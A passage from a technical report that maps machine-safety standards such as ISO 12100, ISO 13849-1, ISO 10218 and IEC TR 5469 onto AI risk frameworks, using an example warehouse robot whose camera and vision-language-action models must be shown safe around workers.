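Fundamental rights don't fit easily into a definition that came from product safety. A collision might happen once in ten years, so its probability is informative. The robot's camera films the staff every working day, so the probability of an interference with their privacy is close to 1, and the assessment depends almost entirely on its severity. Engineers can use injury statistics and decades of practice to judge which physical risks are tolerable, but they have little comparable to draw on for surveillance at work. The draft includes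 an annex on setting acceptability criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, which an ISO 12100 assessment would not help with.

The documents also differ over who decides how much risk is acceptable. In the revised ISO 12100, tolerable risk depends on "the current values of society" and must at least meet legal requirements. NIST leaves risk tolerance to each organisation. CEN-CENELEC requires providers to set objective criteria, taking account of the state of the art, but does not itself specify acceptable levels of risk.

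### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

When a designer relies on a control system to reduce a risk, machine safety standards quantify how reliable that system must be. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL). IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and IEC 62061 applies the same idea to machinery.

Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, relate the two scales through the average rate of dangerous failures:

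| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure every | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 333,000 hours | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 to 1 million hours | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours | 3 |

SIL 4, which covers dangerous failure rates below 10⁻⁸ per hour, has no equivalent among the performance levels. Even the lower end of PL d corresponds to one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years, so a single robot would probably never have one in its working life.

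Robot manufacturers come across both scales. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 robot standards draw on the current editions of both ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061. PL, the scale in ISO 13849-1, is the more familiar. In a survey from 2012 and 2013 that Hauke and colleagues cite, 90% of 715 respondents used ISO 13849-1. ISO and IEC tried to merge the two standards but gave up in 2015.

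The designer finds the required level by asking whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often (more than once every 15 minutes, for example) or for long periods, and whether they could still avoid the accident. For the example robot, the first two answers are yes, so the required level is PL d if people can usually get out of the way and PL e if they can't. A type C standard can set the level directly, as the robot standards do for particular functions.

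A performance level (PL) grades how dependable one risk reduction measure is, not how much risk the machine poses. A safety function with PL e usually belongs to a machine that would be very dangerous without it.

### A detector that misses one person in 10,000

Suppose tests show that the robot's camera model misses a person in one encounter out of 10,000, and that the robot meets people 20 times an hour. If every miss counts as a dangerous failure, the rate is:

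20 × 1/10,000 = 0.002 failures per hour

That is one miss every 500 hours, or about one every three weeks for a robot that runs day and night. Most of these misses would injure nobody, because the person would step aside or the robot would be going elsewhere, but the safety function would still have failed when someone needed it. The upper limit for PL d is 0.000001 failures per hour, so the detector's rate is 2,000 times too high for PL d and 20 times too high even for PL a.

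To get below the PL d limit, the model would have to miss fewer than one encounter in 20 million. Even with no misses, the manufacturer would need about 3 million hours of operation, or 60 million encounters, to be 95% confident that the rate is below the limit. A fleet of 100 robots running continuously would take nearly three and a half years. If the model changed during that time, the earlier hours might no longer count. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the statistics of software failure, treats changed software as a new item, so under its approach the manufacturer would have to start counting again after every update.

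The same detector can get a high safety grade if it is judged against the wrong limits. IEC 61508 has a second set of limits for functions that are rarely needed, based on the probability of failure each time they are needed. In the version printed by NTNU and SINTEF, a Norwegian university and research institute, a probability of one in 10,000 falls within SIL 3. A supplier could therefore quote SIL 3 for a detector that doesn't even reach PL a. But these low-demand limits don't apply to the robot's detector, which has to work every three minutes. ISO 13849-1 covers only functions needed more than once a year, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023).

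### What the failure rate leaves out

The comparison with PL d gives a sense of scale but isn't strictly valid, because the failure rate behind a performance level covers random hardware faults, such as a worn-out relay or a failed chip. Designers calculate this rate from component reliability, circuit structure, how well the system detects its own faults, and how well it resists causes that disable several parts at once.

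When a camera model misses a worker in dark overalls, every component may still be working. Engineers call this kind of failure systematic because its cause lies in the design, the specification or the way people use the product, and only changing one of these removes it. The miss can also be a performance limitation, meaning the model was never able to recognise that worker in that light.

ISO 13849-1 requires measures against systematic failures, such as careful specification, testing and suitable materials, but it gives these failures no failure rate. Hauke and colleagues warn that even the best failure figures are useless if these basics are wrong. The 2023 edition adds a subsection on systematic failures, but DGUV notes that the standard's software section contains no specific requirements for software that uses AI.

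This makes a certificate easy to misread. A camera system's hardware could meet the failure rate for PL d while its model misses one person in 10,000, because the hardware calculation doesn't include the model's misses. Adding a second camera with a second copy of the same model would improve the hardware figure. But if both cameras see a worker from a similar angle and one copy misses him, the other probably will too. Adding a different type of sensor would help more.

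Statistics can still apply to the model, even though IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic. Some engineers argue that this classification leaves nothing random to measure. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* rejects that argument, because the software may always fail on a particular input, but chance affects when that input arrives. Whether a worker in dark overalls crosses the aisle in the next hour is partly random, so the rate of 0.002 misses per hour is meaningful.

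The rate at which a detector misses people describes its performance in a particular factory. Without any change to the robot, the rate may drop if the factory issues bright yellow vests, or rise if it dims the lights to save electricity. The manufacturer can use a high miss rate to reject the detector as the only protection for people in the aisle, but a low one at a single site would not establish PL d for every customer.

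Some standards do try to address the quality of detection. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), a technical specification numbered IEC TS 62998-1, covers safety-related sensors that protect people, "with special attention to systematic capabilities". Its scope includes telling people apart from other objects and testing how the environment affects detection indoors and outdoors. Those conditions would matter for the worker in dark overalls. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a later part of the series, gives guidance on using algorithms to detect people and objects dependably. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a draft of a full standard, IEC 62998-1, with publication expected in September 2027.

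ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses limits of performance most directly. It covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to find and reduce the unknown hazardous ones. For the robot, a person half hidden by a pillar is a known scenario, but a person lying on a pallet might be one that nobody had thought of. A robot manufacturer can borrow this method but cannot use a road vehicle standard to show that a safety function has a particular performance level (PL).

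### Which rows hold

| Machine safety | AI document | Does the row hold? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100: definition of risk | AI Act and prEN 18228: definition of risk | Yes, but the AI documents also cover harm to fundamental rights |
| ISO 12100: three-step reduction | AI Act, Article 9: order of measures | Yes, for health and safety |
| ISO 12100: limits and foreseeable misuse | prEN 18228: intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Largely |
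| ISO 12100: risk assessment | ISO/IEC 42001: AI risk assessment | In one direction only |
| ISO 13849-1: required PL | NIST framework: risk tolerance | No |
| ISO 13849-1: PL achieved | A model's measured accuracy | No |

The rows that map ISO 12100 to the European AI documents are the most useful. A manufacturer whose robot contains a high-risk AI system could use one risk process for both, and Article 9 of the AI Act allows providers to combine AI risk management with risk procedures under other EU laws. The manufacturer would still have to add risks to fundamental rights and keep covering hazards unrelated to AI, such as a badly stacked crate.

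ISO limits foreseeable misuse to what can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The AI Act's definition, which CEN-CENELEC repeats, also includes interaction with other systems. If robots from two companies share an aisle and keep blocking each other, assessors have to consider this as possible misuse in the AI assessment. The machine assessment may cover the same problem under a different heading.

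The right code for the mapping from ISO 12100 (the machine standard) to ISO/IEC 42001 (the AI standard) is "supports (example of)". An ISO 12100 assessment is one source of evidence that the company has considered the risk of injury. The mapping does not hold in reverse, because a complete AI risk register does not show that anyone measured the gap between the robot's arm and the rack. The same caution applies to ISO/IEC 23894.

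The rows on levels of risk look alike but are not equivalent. A required performance level (PL) follows from the hazard, while an organisation using the NIST framework chooses its own risk tolerance. No formula converts a "medium" in an AI risk register into PL c. The two scales can even give opposite results. A register might list a miss rate of one in 10,000 as "low likelihood", although at 20 encounters an hour that rate is far too high for any PL.

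## What the robot standards require and leave out

ISO 10218 sets a default performance level (PL) for nearly every safety function of an industrial robot, so designers don't have to derive every PL from a risk assessment. ISO published new editions of the standard's two parts in February 2025 to replace those of 2011, and the EU cited them in its Official Journal in September 2026. They cover the example robot's arm in great detail, but they leave the hazards of driving to other standards and have no clause on trained models.

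### The robot and its application

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) is for companies that make robots. It treats a robot as "partly completed machinery", since an arm can't do useful work until someone fits a gripper and gives it a task. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) is for integrators, the companies that turn the arm into a working installation. It defines a robot application as a machine that includes the robot, its tool, the workpieces, the task program and any supporting equipment. The workpieces matter because an arm carrying a hot metal bolt poses different hazards from one carrying a box of paper tissues (both are ISO's examples).

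For the same reason, neither part uses the term "collaborative robot", although manufacturers sell many robots under that name. In ISO's view, only an application can be collaborative, since even a light arm with rounded edges is unsafe to stand beside if it is holding a blade.

If the manufacturer of the example robot buys the arm and mounts it on its own wheeled base, the arm's supplier follows Part 1 and the manufacturer, as the integrator, follows Part 2. If a factory instead buys the arm and the base separately and joins them itself, Part 2 applies to the factory. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* warns that buyers who do this may not realise that Part 2 applies to them. The American adoption also has a third part, on requirements for users, according to The Robot Report.

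Both parts now leave the method of risk assessment to ISO 12100. Hartmann and colleagues compared the old and new editions clause by clause and found that a single requirement to follow ISO 12100:2010 had replaced six paragraphs on the subject in Part 1. This simplifies mapping, because a row that holds for the risk assessment in ISO 12100 also holds for the one in ISO 10218. But Part 2 has a list of its own, with 22 tasks that the integrator has to consider, up from 10. The new ones include software integration and changes to the application.

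### Classes and default levels

The 2011 edition generally required PL d with category 3 for the safety functions of every robot. A category in ISO 13849-1 describes the structure of a control circuit, and in category 3 a single fault must not disable the safety function. Designers could already depart from PL d if a risk assessment justified it, but the default was the same whether an arm lifted car doors or test tubes.

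Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. In a Class I robot, the manipulator (the arm) weighs no more than 10 kg, exerts no more than 50 newtons (about the weight of a 5 kg object) and moves no faster than 250 mm per second, which is less than a fifth of walking pace. A robot that exceeds any of these limits belongs to Class II. The usual requirement is PL b for Class I and PL d for Class II, so a safety function on a Class I robot may fail dangerously up to ten times as often. Part 1 includes a binding test of the arm's maximum force, so a manufacturer's declaration is not enough. The example robot's arm would almost certainly be in Class II, because an arm limited to 250 mm per second would unload very slowly.

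Part 2 has a table of safety functions for the whole application. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from a machinery compliance firm, reproduces part of it:

| Safety function | Mandatory? | Result | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Yes | All hazardous functions stop | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Yes | The hazardous functions that protective devices control stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
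| Enabling function | In certain conditions | Protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Yes | Speed stays at or below a set limit of no more than 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

An enabling function protects people working close to a moving robot arm, for instance while programming it. They hold a switch half pressed, and the arm stops if they let go or squeeze harder in fright.

The emergency stop has a lower default than the protective stop, probably because people rely on it less. A protective stop may act every time somebody steps too close, perhaps hundreds of times a day, while the emergency stop is a backup for when other measures have failed. A compliance officer who knows robots mainly by the red emergency stop button could easily mistake it for the most reliable part of the system.

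The 2025 edition also adds a "normal stop" for routine shutdowns, such as at the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions, one aim is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. This could help a company that monitors its AI for incidents, because the number of emergency stops is a better guide to incidents when fewer of them are routine shutdowns.

A designer can accept a default level or choose another after a more comprehensive risk assessment, which requires more documentation. IBF Solutions calls the table of defaults informative, but ISO's list of contents marks the annex on safety function performance as normative, which makes it binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. The designer therefore has to do the assessment before departing from a default.

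This option would not rescue the example robot's camera model, which misses people too often even for PL a.

### Distance and contact

For nearly a decade the detailed rules for people working beside robots were in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, from 2016. Most of its requirements are now in Part 2, which describes three methods:

- Hand-guided control: a worker leads the arm by hand.
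- Speed and separation monitoring: the robot slows or stops before a person can reach it.
- Power and force limiting: the robot may touch people, but too gently to injure them.

Speed and separation monitoring depends on a protective distance, and the formula for it is now a binding part of the standard. In simplified form, the distance has to cover how far the person walks while the system reacts and the arm stops, plus how far the arm travels in that time, plus some margins. Suppose the robot is parked at a machine and its arm swings at 1 metre per second towards someone who is approaching at 1.6 metres per second. The system takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes steadily for 0.4 seconds, which takes another 0.2 metres:

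Person: 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.96 m

Arm: (1 × 0.2) + 0.2 = 0.40 m

Total: 1.36 m, plus margins

If a camera model needs 0.5 seconds to recognise a person, the distance rises to 2.14 metres. The integrator can therefore calculate how much extra floor space a slow model requires. But the formula works only if the system eventually detects the person, and no distance is long enough to protect someone the model misses altogether.

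Power and force limiting relies on force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, with separate limits for two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps part of the body, such as a hand against a table. In transient contact, it bumps into someone who can move away. IBF Solutions explains that pressure matters most for sharp edges and force for broad surfaces. An arm that pushes with 50 newtons through a pad of 10 square centimetres exerts a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre. The same force through the corner of a metal bracket, with a contact area of half a square centimetre, produces 20 times the pressure.

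Hartmann and colleagues describe the original tables as pain thresholds and report that the values haven't changed. The limits are in an informative annex, but the main text refers to it. Part 2 now requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures. It also requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the face or head.

The measurements are harder to plan for a robot that uses a vision-language-action model. Hartmann and colleagues note that the integrator picks the critical points from experience. That works reasonably well when the arm repeats the same path all day. The example robot's path depends on the camera image and the instruction, and the arm may pick up the same bracket by either end, leaving a different edge exposed. The integrator would have to find the worst contact the arm could make anywhere within reach, or limit the arm's speed and force so strictly that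 even the worst contact is tolerable. Hartmann and colleagues suggest using simulation to find the critical points, but for this robot the integrator would have to simulate thousands of different runs and could still miss the worst one.

### Robots that need another standard

Part 2 excludes industrial robots used underwater, in military or law enforcement work, in aircraft and space, in medicine and healthcare, or to lift people. It also excludes prosthetics, consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, and general lifting machines such as cranes and forklift trucks. It doesn't exclude laboratory automation, because ISO doesn't count it as medical.

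Part 2 separately lists hazards that it does not cover even when the robot itself is in scope, including noise, radiation and explosive atmospheres. Two others on the list directly affect the example robot. One is mobility, when an arm is on a mobile platform or a driverless truck, and the other is access by the public or by "non-working adults". A factory that lets a school party walk through the aisles would have to assess that risk without guidance from ISO 10218.

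The arm itself is in scope. ISO defines an industrial robot as fixed in place or fixed to a mobile platform, which is wider than ANSI's description of large machines in fixed positions. The driving belongs elsewhere, and several of the standards for mobile and service robots are unfinished:

| Standard | Robots it covers | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Published |
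| ISO 26058-1 | Other industrial mobile robots | Working draft |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance | Committee draft |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014 edition published; final draft of its successor awaiting approval |

The example robot's base carries loads around a factory without a driver, so it probably counts as a driverless truck under ISO 3691-4. According to ISO's page for the working draft of *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, the planned standard excludes industrial trucks because ISO 3691-4 already covers them. The compliance team therefore needs two type C standards, ISO 10218 for the arm and ISO 3691-4 for the base. In its own ISO 12100 risk assessment, the team also has to identify and address hazards that arise only from the combination, such as the robot tipping over if it brakes hard with a heavy part at the end of an outstretched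 arm.

Robots that have to balance need different rules. Cutting the power normally makes a machine safer, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on somebody. ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. It would become relevant if the manufacturer replaced the example robot's base with one that balances on two wheels.

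Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 and should take three years, which would mean publication in about mid-2028. It says the group wants to leave manufacturers enough freedom to keep up with advances in AI-driven control. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (2026), Koetsier expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months of October 2026, possibly before the standard is published.

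ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the draft successor to the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, covers personal and commercial uses but excludes industrial and medical ones. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 but had not published it by mid-2026. A guide for the French trade magazine Robot Magazine reviewed this draft, ISO 25785-1 and three other ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a September 2026 summary of the guide, reports that ISO had published none of the five. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that China plans to have at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028.

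Le Fil Robotique also stresses that the applicable standard depends on what a robot does, not what it looks like. The same humanoid could come under one standard on a production line and another as a receptionist. A proposed type B standard, ISO 25874, may eventually provide a fallback for robots that no type C standard covers. The proposal went out for comment in the UK in 2025, according to the trade association MTA.

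### Nothing specific on machine learning

No clause title in either part of ISO 10218 mentions AI or machine learning. Part 2 makes about 40 other standards binding, including ones on hydraulics, lighting and warning signs, but none on AI. Hartmann and colleagues report no AI requirement either, although their comparison covers cybersecurity and software settings at length. A robot with trained models must still meet the general requirements, including the same performance levels as a robot with entirely hand-written code.

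The revision of ISO 12100, which adds material on AI, won't automatically change this. Part 2 of ISO 10218 cites the 2010 edition by date, and ISO states that for dated references "only the edition cited applies". A designer could still consult the new edition, but ISO would have to amend ISO 10218 to make it binding there. The last revision of ISO 10218 came 14 years after the previous edition.

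Some concepts in ISO 10218 also fit trained models badly. The standard counts a task program as part of a robot application, and Part 2 has an optional high-speed mode in which a worker holding an enabling switch can check that the program is correct. A traditional program is a list of movements, so watching it run once shows nearly everything it does. A vision-language-action model has no such list, so watching it deliver one gearbox safely shows little about the next delivery, when a ladder may be in the way.

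### Robot requirements against AI topics

The table below shows how far ISO 10218 covers six topics that come up in AI frameworks and the EU AI Act. "Full" would mean a manufacturer that follows ISO 10218 has nothing left to do on the topic. "Partial" means it has some of the evidence it needs, and "none" means it has to start from scratch.

| AI topic | Closest requirements in ISO 10218 | Coverage |
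|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | A handbook with 18 subsections for the robot and 23 for the application | Partial |
| Accuracy | Validation of safety functions; measurement of contact forces | Partial |
| Transparency | Performance level, inputs, outputs and response time of each safety function | Partial |
| Logging | Checksums that identify safety settings | None |
| Bias | No clause | None |
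| Data quality | No clause | None |

No topic is rated "full", though instructions for use come closest. The handbook covers topics such as intended use, maintenance, emergencies and cybersecurity, and an AI framework would call for much of the same information. The factory that buys the example robot also needs to know how often the camera model misses people and under what conditions the manufacturer tested the model. The manufacturer could include this under intended use or functional safety, but ISO 10218 has no heading specifically for it.

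The accuracy requirements in ISO 10218 are mostly physical. Hartmann and colleagues report that manufacturers have to measure stopping time and distance at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach if the robot has no safety function that limits either. There is no such schedule for testing whether a model recognises people who are crouching or half hidden by a pillar. Manufacturers have to design those tests themselves and decide how many are enough.

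The entry for transparency is similar. A safety engineer can use the handbook to trace a signal from a sensor to the brakes and see how reliable the hardware is along the way, but it would not help the engineer find out why the model misclassified a kneeling electrician as a pallet.

The "none" for logging is slightly harsh, because a checksum could show after an accident that nobody had altered the robot's speed limit. A checksum is a short code that software calculates from a set of data, and it almost always changes if the data change. But investigators would also want the camera images, the model's output and the version of the model that was running, and a manufacturer could follow ISO 10218 and have none of these. The AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically.

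Bias in a model that detects people can cause injuries. Suppose one encounter in 500 is with a wheelchair user, and the model misses one wheelchair user in 100 but only one in 12,500 other people. The overall miss rate is about one in 10,000, but the robot is 125 times as likely to miss a wheelchair user as anyone else. Designers doing a thorough ISO 12100 risk assessment might catch this, because they have to consider who will be near the machine. An AI framework makes it much more likely that someone will break down the test results by group.

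On data quality, the manufacturer could train the camera model entirely on images from one brightly lit factory and still fully comply with ISO 10218. The table also makes the manufacturer's position look better than it is, because it applies only to the arm. The camera model is used mostly while the robot is driving, and Part 2 does not cover driving hazards. The team would have to repeat the comparison with ISO 3691-4 before relying on any "partial" entry for the aisles.

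## AI inside and outside a safety function

The usual methods of showing that software meets a performance level (PL) depend on engineers having specified in advance what it should do. Nobody can do that completely for a model that recognises people. A manufacturer can look for other evidence about the model, or assign the safety function to a simpler system that supervises the model.

### Software without a specification

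Lundteigen's university course text *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* gives the example of software that must shut down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. Engineers specify which sensor to read, which valve to close and how quickly (half a second, in one example). They write code for each requirement and test the code against it. A reviewer can then trace every requirement to the code that meets it, and can question any code that doesn't correspond to a requirement.

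The example robot's camera model would be required to detect every person. ISO and IEC's technical report TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), discusses the similar goal of detecting all pedestrians on a road. The engineers would have to define every case in advance, including someone in a wheelchair, and would never finish.

In machine learning, the training data take the place of the specification. Suppose the manufacturer discovers that the model misses people in dark overalls and adds pictures of them to the data. Retraining can change the whole model, whereas a fix in ordinary software is often confined to one piece of code that engineers can test separately. The retrained model may get better at detecting people in dark overalls but worse at detecting people carrying boxes, so the manufacturer has to repeat the old tests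 as well as run the new ones.

Some requirements can still be specified. TR 5469 points to standards for protective sensors, which define person detection as a certain number of pixels or samples returning a value within a given tolerance. This definition works for any kind of software. It gives testers a pass mark, but it doesn't help them predict how the model will perform on an image unlike those in the test.

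In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), Ladkin argues that the methods in IEC 61508 cannot handle "black box" software, whose inner workings nobody can analyse. Statistical testing could in theory fill the gap, but Ladkin calls its use for safety software controversial.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still current, has very little on AI. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineer's blog post, the part on software (IEC 61508-3) rates AI "not recommended" above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. Lundteigen goes further and says the edition does not permit AI.

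The rating seems to apply to AI that corrects faults, which is a different job from detecting people. In TR 5469, the entry's full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it comes from a list of techniques for designing software architecture. The bigger obstacle for the camera model is probably the set of general properties that IEC 61508-3 calls for in safety software. Lundteigen picks out four that are difficult to achieve with AI: a correct specification, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour.

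### The scheme in TR 5469

TR 5469 covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions:

- AI carries out the safety function. The camera model detects a person and slows the robot.
- A conventional safety function guards equipment that AI controls. A laser scanner and a simple controller stop the robot if the vision-language-action model drives it at somebody.
- AI helps engineers to design a safety function. A language model drafts the code for a protective stop.

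The report then offers an example of a classification scheme with two scales. The usage level describes how closely the AI is involved in the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automatic decisions | The camera model slows the robot |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model warns technicians that the scanner's window is dirty |
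| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model drafts the code for a protective stop |
| B2 | Only in development, without automatic decisions | A model suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The vision-language-action model affects how often the robot needs a protective stop |
| D | Outside the safety function, and too well separated to affect it | A model on its own computer predicts when the battery will wear out |

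The technology class depends on whether existing methods are enough to develop and check the AI. For class I, engineers can do both using existing functional safety standards. A simple formula with hand-picked parameters can qualify, as can the software libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic. For class II, those standards cover only part of what is necessary, but other known methods can cover the rest. A small network that recognises a few shapes under controlled lighting might be an example. For class III, no known methods are enough. A vision-language-action model that accepts any instruction in ordinary language probably belongs here for now.

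TR 5469 says only that deep learning models are more likely to be in class II or III, so the manufacturer has to argue for one or the other. The class depends partly on the state of research, and a model could move from class III to class II without changing if somebody found a better way to test it.

At usage level D, existing standards are sufficient for all three classes of technology. At levels A1 to C, Class I can follow existing standards, Class II needs additional requirements, and Class III has no accepted route. The AI may keep learning during use only at level D. EU law has its own rules for safety components that keep learning. The example robot doesn't learn at work, so the level D restriction doesn't affect it.

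TR 5469 is unusual in including both definitions of risk, the one about harm and the one about objectives. It uses the first, but its definition of harm, taken from IEC 61508, includes damage to property. Damage to a pallet of gearboxes therefore counts as harm under TR 5469 but not under ISO 12100. A mapping between TR 5469 and ISO 12100 should not treat their definitions of risk as equivalent.

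TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so nobody can comply with it as they can with ISO 13849-1. Ladkin warns that this distinction matters less outside standards work, because courts may treat any IEC document as a guide to what the profession considers good practice.

Ladkin also questions whether the report's description of AI is general enough. The wording he analyses describes a model that contains knowledge and an algorithm that uses it, for example to make a prediction. He compares this with experiments in which NASA landed an MD-11 airliner using only engine thrust. A neural network translated the pilots' ordinary commands into thrust commands and kept adapting in flight, rather than returning query results for other software to act on.

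The Indian edition's version of the passage refers instead to a model and its parameters, so some of this criticism may not apply to the final text. The criticism is still relevant to the example robot. The camera model produces something like a prediction ("there is a person here"), which conventional software can check before acting on it. The vision-language-action model produces movements directly, so any check has to work on the movements.

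### Requirements on the way

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the three-part technical specification that will succeed TR 5469, will contain requirements. These are in part 1 and, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, are for use together with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance, and part 3 gives examples. All three parts keep TR 5469's three cases. A joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.

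ISO/IEC registered part 1 as a project in May 2024. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its ballot closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and a committee draft can change considerably before publication.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?*, and voting on parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC (2026) lists a clarification of how part 1 applies to AI among the main changes. A draft of the new scope, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, uses the classes from TR 5469. The standard would apply on its own to class I software, and together with the requirements of TS 22440 to class II software. The draft doesn't extend the standard to class III software, but it does allow a SIL for the hardware that runs such software.

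This would give some trained models a route, replacing a table entry that discourages their use. But the route for class II depends on requirements in TS 22440, so manufacturers will have to wait for them if the new IEC 61508 comes out first. The software part of IEC 61508 will not supply those requirements, since IEC does not list AI among the main changes to that part.

In Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a consultant at the firm doubts that AI is mature enough for detailed rules. The consultant expects it to be ready at about the same time as an AI app that can reliably tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The consultant also notes that nobody has settled how much statistical testing is enough.

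### A monitor between the model and the wheels

Manufacturers don't have to wait for this debate to end if a conventional device can carry out the safety function. In the usual design, the trained model proposes a movement and a simple monitor decides whether to allow it. Engineers sometimes call this a safety cage. On the example robot it could work like this:

1. The vision-language-action model commands the robot to drive forward at 1.5 metres per second.
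2. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object ahead.
3. The monitor looks up the highest speed at which the robot could still stop in time.
4. If the commanded speed is lower, the monitor passes the command on. If it is higher, the monitor reduces the speed or stops the robot.

The calculation behind step 3 resembles the one for the arm in ISO 10218. This example assumes that the system reacts in 0.2 seconds, the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, and a person may be walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 0.86 metres in the 0.95 seconds it takes to stop. The person covers 1.52 metres in that time, so the monitor needs a clear distance of 2.38 metres plus margins. If the robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second, the monitor needs 0.88 metres plus margins.

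Engineers can write these rules down, check them line by line and test them at every speed. The monitor can treat everything in the robot's path as a person, so it doesn't have to recognise people. The robot will still slow down even if the model outputs an absurd command.

The drawback is that the robot also slows down for pallets. TR 5469 warns that crude limits can leave the AI doing little more than imitating the limiter, which defeats the purpose of installing it. A better monitor calculates from the robot's motion which states the robot can still recover from. It has to intervene before the robot reaches the limit, since a loaded robot can't stop instantly.

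TR 5469 also describes arrangements in which several different models vote, or in which a detector looks for inputs unlike the training data and switches to a conventional backup controller. If the detector is itself a trained model, the manufacturer has to justify that it is independent enough of the model it supervises. A model's own confidence is not a dependable signal, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

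In a mapping, the speed monitor "supports (example of)" Measure 2.6, the NIST framework's safety outcome. The monitor reacts to distance and speed, so it covers only cases where a gap in the model's knowledge could lead to a collision. A detector for unfamiliar inputs addresses more of the outcome but is harder to certify.

### Classifying the robot's two models

The same camera model can have two different usage levels, depending on what else is on the robot:

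| Design | Camera model | Vision-language-action model | What needs evidence for PL d |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera model alone protects people | A1 | C | Camera, model and brakes |
| A scanner and monitor protect people, and the camera model slows the robot earlier | C | C, or possibly D | Scanner, monitor and brakes |

In the first design, the camera model makes automatic decisions in the safety function, so it is at level A1. It needs evidence that it meets the full performance level, which for PL d meant missing fewer than one encounter in 20 million.

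In the second design, the camera model supplements the scanner. It might recognise a worker who is about to step out from behind a rack and slow the robot before the scanner can detect them. TR 5469 places AI at level C if it clearly provides additional risk reduction and its failure would not make the risk unacceptable. A model that misses one person in 10,000 could be quite useful in this role.

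The evidence also changes when the camera model is outside the safety function. The safety engineer can calculate the hardware failure rates of the scanner, monitor and brakes from component data and check the monitor's code against its specification. The manufacturer still has to test the camera model, but doesn't need 3 million hours without a miss. The calculation for the monitor remains valid for a new version of the model as long as that version doesn't break any of the assumptions behind the monitor.

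The design works only if the manufacturer doesn't rely on the camera model for safety. Suppose the scanner sweeps a single plane just above the floor, and the camera is the only device that could detect a worker leaning into the aisle from a platform. For that hazard, the camera model is again the safety function and returns to level A1. TR 5469, following IEC 61508, defines a safety function in relation to "a specific hazardous event", so the team should classify each model separately for each hazard rather than give the whole robot one label.

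### Whether the monitor makes the model irrelevant

A monitor is attractive because a manufacturer could, in principle, certify it once and then use it with any model. This largely holds for collisions, since if the monitor is sound, a safety assessor doesn't need to understand why the vision-language-action model chose a particular route.

TR 5469 doesn't go quite that far, because AI at level C still needs its own requirements. One of its examples of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Suppose the monitor fails to react in one dangerous approach out of a million, and the model drives the robot towards somebody once a day. The monitor would then fail about once in 2,700 years. If an update made the model do this 100 times a day, the monitor would fail about once in 27 years. Across a fleet of 100 such robots, there would be about one failure every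 100 days.

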